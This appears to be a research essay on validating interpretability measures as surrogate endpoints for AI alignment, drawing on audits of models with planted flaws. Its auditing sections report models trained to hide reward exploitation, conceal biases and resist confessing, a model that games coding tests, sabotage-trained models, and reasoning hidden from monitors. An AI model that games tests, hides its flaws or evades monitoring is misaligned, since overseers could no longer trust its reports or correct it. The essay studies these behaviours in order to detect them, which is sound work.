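In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes that developers will one day give AI models something like a brain scan. He compares this to a doctor using an MRI scan to diagnose a disease, prescribing a drug, and scanning the patient again to see how the treatment is going. The second scan is a surrogate endpoint because the doctor uses it to infer what will happen to the patient. A scan of a model after alignment training would also be a surrogate, and before relying on it, developers would need evidence similar to that used to validate surrogates in medicine.

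Barez and colleagues report that researchers have no widely accepted standards for evaluating internal methods. Medicine's experience suggests six requirements for a mechanistic endpoint.

| Requirement | A result that would count against the measure |
|---|---|
| The instrument measures what it is named for | A "deception" reading rises when the model writes honestly about fraud |
| Changing the internal state changes conduct | Researchers suppress the state and the misconduct continues |
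| The measure covers other routes to the same harm | A model with a clean reading does the harm by another process |
| Shifts in the measure predict shifts in conduct across many training runs | The runs that improve the reading most are not the ones that improve conduct most |
| The relationship holds for new models and training methods | The measure works on one generation of models and fails on the next |
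| Developers keep the measure out of training | The reading improves because the training aimed at it |

### Does the instrument measure what its name claims?

An internal measure would need to give about the same result when repeated. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations down into features, but Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, note that it is hard to get consistent features from different training runs. If two autoencoders trained on the same model produce different features, a developer's conclusion about whether the model is deceptive could depend on which autoencoder they used.

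Researchers also need control tests, which check whether the measure would give the same reading if the property it is named for were absent. To test a probe, they can train an identical classifier on randomly assigned labels. If that classifier is nearly as accurate, the probe's accuracy may come from the classifier's flexibility rather than from anything the model represents.

Some newer instruments give their readings in plain English, which makes errors easier to spot. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They scored the pair by

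variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A score of 0 means the descriptions were no more useful than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 means the activations were rebuilt perfectly. The trained versions scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions sometimes contain false claims about the text the model was reading. If a passage mentions a historical dynasty, for example, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in it. These errors usually fit the passage's theme, and a claim that recurs across several neighbouring words is more likely to be true. The descriptions are accurate enough to suggest hypotheses, but an endpoint may depend on a finer distinction, such as whether a model suspected it was in a test or was just reading about tests.

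Barez and colleagues describe a deeper difficulty, which they call the proxy fidelity problem. When researchers can't interpret a model directly, they often train a simpler stand-in to imitate its activations and study that instead. But two networks can produce the same output by different steps, just as one calculator could multiply by repeated addition and another by looking up answers in a table. So the original model may have a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the stand-in, and the stand-in may contain mechanisms that the original lacks.

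One way to check a stand-in is to swap part of a computation and see whether the result changes as predicted. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for "Dallas" activates one for "Texas", which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". Researchers could replace the "Texas" activity with activity recorded from a question about Oakland, and if their explanation is right, the model should answer "Sacramento". Barez and colleagues consider such tests promising and suggest training stand-ins to pass them, although researchers can only swap the steps they know about.

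Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that stand-ins may be unnecessary. Many researchers adopted them because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks the field misread this evidence. In the last layer of one well-known image network, almost no neurons were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after ordinary improvements to the network's design.

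Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and it has some support in language models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that single neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Studying neurons directly would avoid the proxy fidelity problem, but someone would still have to decide what each neuron means, and Barez and colleagues point out that several descriptions can fit the same causal evidence.

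### Changing the internal state has to change conduct

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether changing what their instrument described would change what a model wrote. They used a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The instrument's description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and its carrots to cheese, and rebuilt one activation from the original description and one from the edited version. They then shifted the model's own activation in the direction of the difference between the two.

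With strong enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This is decent evidence that the description had identified something the model used. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

An endpoint also needs to capture most of the effect of training. The toxic neurons in the earlier experiments failed this requirement, although they influenced what the models wrote.

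The effect should also match the measure's name. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried to make models reveal hidden flaws by steering them towards honesty, using a direction computed from honest and dishonest responses. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. The direction affected their behaviour, but "readiness to confess" would describe it better than "honesty".

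### When does finding nothing mean something?

A developer will usually want an internal measure to show that something is absent. This is much harder than showing that it is present, which may take only one clear example. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, a developer who checked every known feature and found none for deceiving users would have checked at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

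Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) that internal methods are unlikely to become highly reliable. One of his main reasons is that it is unclear how much of a model researchers would have to understand before they could be sure they hadn't missed something. In the discussion of the post, one reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for no more than about 20 to 50% of the tiny parts of models that they address.

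The suggestion is clever because it would turn partial understanding into a guarantee. But the understood part would have to work well without the rest. It would also have to be harmless, which isn't certain even if each piece makes sense separately.

Internal evidence can still expose a route that a behavioural score misses. Shone and Dunlap studied "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. The methods lower a model's accuracy on questions about the subject, but by examining neurons, they found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

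The value of a clean result depends on how often the method finds a flaw when there is one. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden flaw and the method never gives false alarms. If it finds 90% of flaws, a model with a clean result has about a 1% chance of being flawed. If it finds only half, the chance is about 5%, still about half the original risk. Researchers therefore need to know the method's miss rate, which they can't learn by examining one model more closely.

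### Predicting conduct across training runs and in new models

An internal measure would have trial-level validity if changes in it predicted changes in behaviour across many runs of alignment training. Results from the monitor with seven trait directions came fairly close to showing this, but only for training that made models worse.

A handful of models would not be enough to validate the measure. Suppose the correlation between the two shifts is 0.8, so that R² is 0.64. With 10 independent training runs, the 95% confidence interval for R² would run from about 0.12 to 0.90, so the measure could be anything from nearly useless to excellent. With 50 runs, the interval would run from about 0.45 to 0.78. Researchers could do 50 runs with small models, but they would then have to show that the relationship also holds for large ones.

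An internal measure is harder to apply to a new model than a blood pressure measurement is to a new patient. Doctors can use the same cuff on nearly everyone, but researchers usually have to fit a probe or an autoencoder to each model separately. They then need evidence that each new one measures the same thing as the last.

Barez and colleagues warn that even when the model stays the same, monitors and steering methods that work well on familiar inputs can become much less reliable on unfamiliar ones. New model designs create other problems. Many recent models contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few for each piece of text. If researchers alter an activation in one layer, the model may use different experts in later layers, which makes it hard to tell how much of the change in output came from the alteration itself and how much from the switch in experts.

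Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing anything down. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable of this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey sees this as a reason to develop internal monitoring urgently. It is also a reason to recheck measures validated on older models, because newer models may do more of their computation where those measures were never tested.

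### Keeping the measure out of training

Training a model to produce good readings can improve the readings without improving the model. Amodei therefore wants developers to treat interpretability like a test set, the questions researchers hold back from training to find out what a model has learned. He would be very hesitant to train production models on internal readings. He also warns against checking the readings too often in one training run, because each decision based on them leaks a little information about the test into training.

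There is a reasonable case for using some measures in training anyway. A measure held in reserve helps a developer reject bad models but doesn't make good ones more common. The odds that a model is safe once it has passed a check are

odds after passing = odds before × (chance that a safe model passes / chance that an unsafe model passes)

Suppose half of a developer's training runs produce a safe model, and a check kept out of training passes 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. Passing raises the odds that a model is safe from 1:1 to 3:1, so 75% of the models that pass are safe. If the developer trained on the check instead, every unsafe model might learn to pass, and the check would no longer help identify safe models. The developer would still be better off if this training raised the share of safe models to 80%, but worse off if it raised the share only to 70%.

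Nobody knows these percentages for a real model, so there is no general rule about which measures to train on. A sensible compromise is to train on some measures and hold back others, including the ones researchers trust most. The measures held back have to be very different from the ones used in training. For example, scores on two deception probes built from the same examples would probably improve together whether or not the model became more honest.

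### The problem of circular validation

An internal measure held in reserve still has to be checked against something, and researchers mostly use behavioural scores. But they wanted an internal measure because they doubted those scores. If a behavioural test gives the wrong result for some models, a monitor calibrated on that test will have the same error.

Suppose an internal measure and a behavioural test agree about 90 of 100 models, and the other 10 behaved well in the test but had bad internal readings. Those readings could be false alarms, or the models could be behaving well only when they recognise a test. A researcher who assumes the test is right will count all 10 readings as errors and adjust the measure until it agrees with the test. The measure would then be useless for its original purpose of detecting problems that the test misses.

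Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they measured whether a model suspected a test without saying so. They couldn't check the readings against the model's beliefs, which nobody can observe, so they compared readings on inputs that should make the model more or less suspicious. The readings showed suspicion more often on tests than on real conversations, and less often when the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. This is useful evidence, but an instrument that responded only to artificial wording could produce the same pattern.

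The researchers had a better check in another case. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The internal descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language. The faulty data were independent evidence because they came from neither a behavioural score nor another internal reading.

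Most misconduct won't be so easy to explain from the training data. Developers can check common faults against what happens after release, but not the rare and severe ones. For those, the main way to avoid circular validation is to use test models with planted flaws.

### Auditing models with planted flaws

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward system and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the problem. Amodei says that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. The result was encouraging, but four teams are too few to establish a success rate. If each had the same chance of success, that chance could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%. All four also examined the same model, so we can't tell from this exercise how well the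 tools would work on other problems.

Human teams can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so later researchers have used AI agents as auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an agent the model built by Marks and colleagues. The agent found the root cause of the misalignment more effectively with the plain-English descriptions than with other methods, and could succeed without access to the training data that caused the misalignment.

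Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models with 14 different planted flaws. One model secretly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another invented citations about AI safety. The researchers planted each flaw by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

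An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with 10 guesses about the flaw, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus automated prompts that ask the model to continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus automated prompts that ask the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
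| Chat, plus automated prompts that supply the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work only with the model's inputs and outputs. Internal tools helped with some models and not others.

| How the researchers planted the flaw | Training against confession | Average effect of five internal tools on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
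| Documents | Examples of not confessing | Up 6.7 points |
| Conversations | Examples of not confessing | Roughly none |
| Documents | Also penalised confessions | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Also penalised confessions | Down 3.8 points |

This is the AI equivalent of a surrogate endpoint that works for one class of drug and fails for another. A researcher who had tried the internal tools only on the models in the top row would have concluded that the tools were helpful in general.

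The poor results were partly due to the agent. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming, a strong clue, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the flaw. In other cases the tools helped a lot. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with a tool that answers questions about activations. A more capable agent might get better results from the same tools.

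The success rates also leave out false alarms. Every model in the benchmark had a planted flaw, and the agent had instructions to find it and could make 10 guesses. A developer auditing a new model doesn't know whether it has a flaw. An auditor that always produced 10 suspicions would do well on the benchmark but would be little help in deciding whether to release a model.

Anthropic has also tested its own release process this way. In January 2026 it reported an audit meant to catch models it had trained to sabotage the company overtly. According to *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a summary of that month's research, the audit caught these models, but only because people read transcripts themselves. Automated agents working alone missed subtle sabotage.

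### How many test models would be enough?

Suppose that an internal measure finds the flaw in every one of *n* independent test models. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Independent test models, with no misses | Highest plausible miss rate |
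|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 56 | 5.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that a measure misses fewer than 1% of flaws would therefore take about 300 test models with no misses. One miss would raise the number to about 475.

Independent test models are also scarce. The main results of Sheshadri and colleagues come from 56 variants of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, with each of the 14 flaws appearing in four of them. A measure that can find a flaw in one variant can probably find it in the other three, so the sample for testing whether it works on a wide range of flaws is closer to 14 than to 56. Only one base model is available to test whether the measure works across base models, so even a perfect record would leave almost any miss rate possible. The researchers also released versions built on a smaller Qwen model, which would raise the number of base models to two.

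Survey statisticians have a formula for samples that come in groups. If each group has *m* members and the correlation within groups is ρ, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a developer builds 300 test models, 30 variants of each of 10 base models, and the measure has no misses. If the correlation in misses among variants of the same base model is 0.2, the effective sample size is only about 44, so the highest plausible miss rate is nearly 7% instead of 1%. The developer would have to assume a value for the correlation, because it describes how misses cluster and can't be estimated when there are none. Adding base models would be much more useful than adding variants, but it would also cost much more.

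Current methods are far from meeting the standard in these calculations. In the experiments with 56 models, the best tool missed 42% of the flaws.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, so even a perfect record on planted flaws would not show that a measure can find natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues planted flaws by training on narrow sets of examples, and they cite evidence that such training changes a small, interpretable part of what a model represents. A flaw that develops over months of varied training may be spread much more widely.

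Some tools may detect traces of how a flaw was planted rather than the flaw itself. Asking a model to continue raw text worked best on models that had learned their flaws from documents, where it found up to 87% of the flaws, probably because it led the models to reproduce those documents. Few natural flaws will have 40,000 training documents describing them.

Other differences make planted flaws harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, whereas a natural flaw may be obvious to anyone who looks in the right place. But a reader of Nanda's post pointed out that companies put far more effort into making real models sound friendly than researchers put into test models. A real model's outputs may therefore reveal less about its flaws than a test model's do. If so, experiments on planted flaws overstate how well output-based tools work compared with internal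 ones.

Researchers could learn more by using natural flaws that have already come to light. After an incident, a developer could give the model to auditors who hadn't heard about it and see whether they found the problem. This test would be much less artificial, but the sample would still be biased because it would contain only known flaws. A measure that detected all of them might still miss the kind that nobody notices.

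### How much do researchers expect from internal measures?

In 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to have interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was also willing to bet strongly that it would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years. Detecting most problems would be a major achievement, but a developer would need a much higher standard to treat a clean scan as proof of safety.

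Nanda doubts that either internal or behavioural methods will provide high reliability for systems much more intelligent than people, unless there is a breakthrough. He suggests "high reliability" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Showing that a measure misses no more than 1 flaw in 1,000 would alone require a perfect record on 3,000 independent test models. He thinks people who favour internal methods often hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than their own tools.

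He still thinks internal measures are useful, because they may fail in different cases from behavioural tests. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of flaws and an internal measure misses 40%. If the misses are independent, only 8% of flaws escape both. If the internal measure misses every flaw that the tests miss, it adds nothing. An internal measure can therefore be useful well before it is good enough to replace a behavioural score. Researchers can plant flaws to measure how much the misses overlap.

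Nanda's team at Google DeepMind and Anthropic's team have both since become more practical. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda's team described moving from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems where it could measure its progress. A year later, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to understand models fully to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Anthropic now uses production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team judges that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

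That judgement carries weight because Anthropic has invested heavily in interpretability and has reason to want it to succeed. Independent assessments are similarly cautious. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. According to Barez and colleagues, the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested. They recommend internal methods as one layer of protection among several. Sengupta and colleagues are more optimistic, and want auditors, insurers and certification bodies to use causal evidence from inside models. But they warn of "explanation theater", in which a compelling account of a model fails under scrutiny.

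A more fundamental objection is that alignment isn't a property of a model alone. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records because a manager told it to. The agent did the right thing if the customer had asked for this, but it helped to commit a crime if the manager was covering up a fraud. The agent could have received the same message and carried out the same computation in both cases, so no one could distinguish them by scanning the model.

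A complete account of a model's computation wouldn't settle whether its actions were good, but this objection has less force against narrower claims, such as that a model concealed information from its user or used data without permission. It also has less force against a surrogate, which only has to predict the outcome. Lowering blood pressure saves lives, even though surviving a stroke depends partly on how quickly someone reaches a hospital, which no blood pressure reading can show. If models with fewer internal signs of concealment did less harm across the settings where people use them, the measure would be useful even though it left out the managers and customers. Developers would have to recheck the relationship whenever they gave models a new kind of work.
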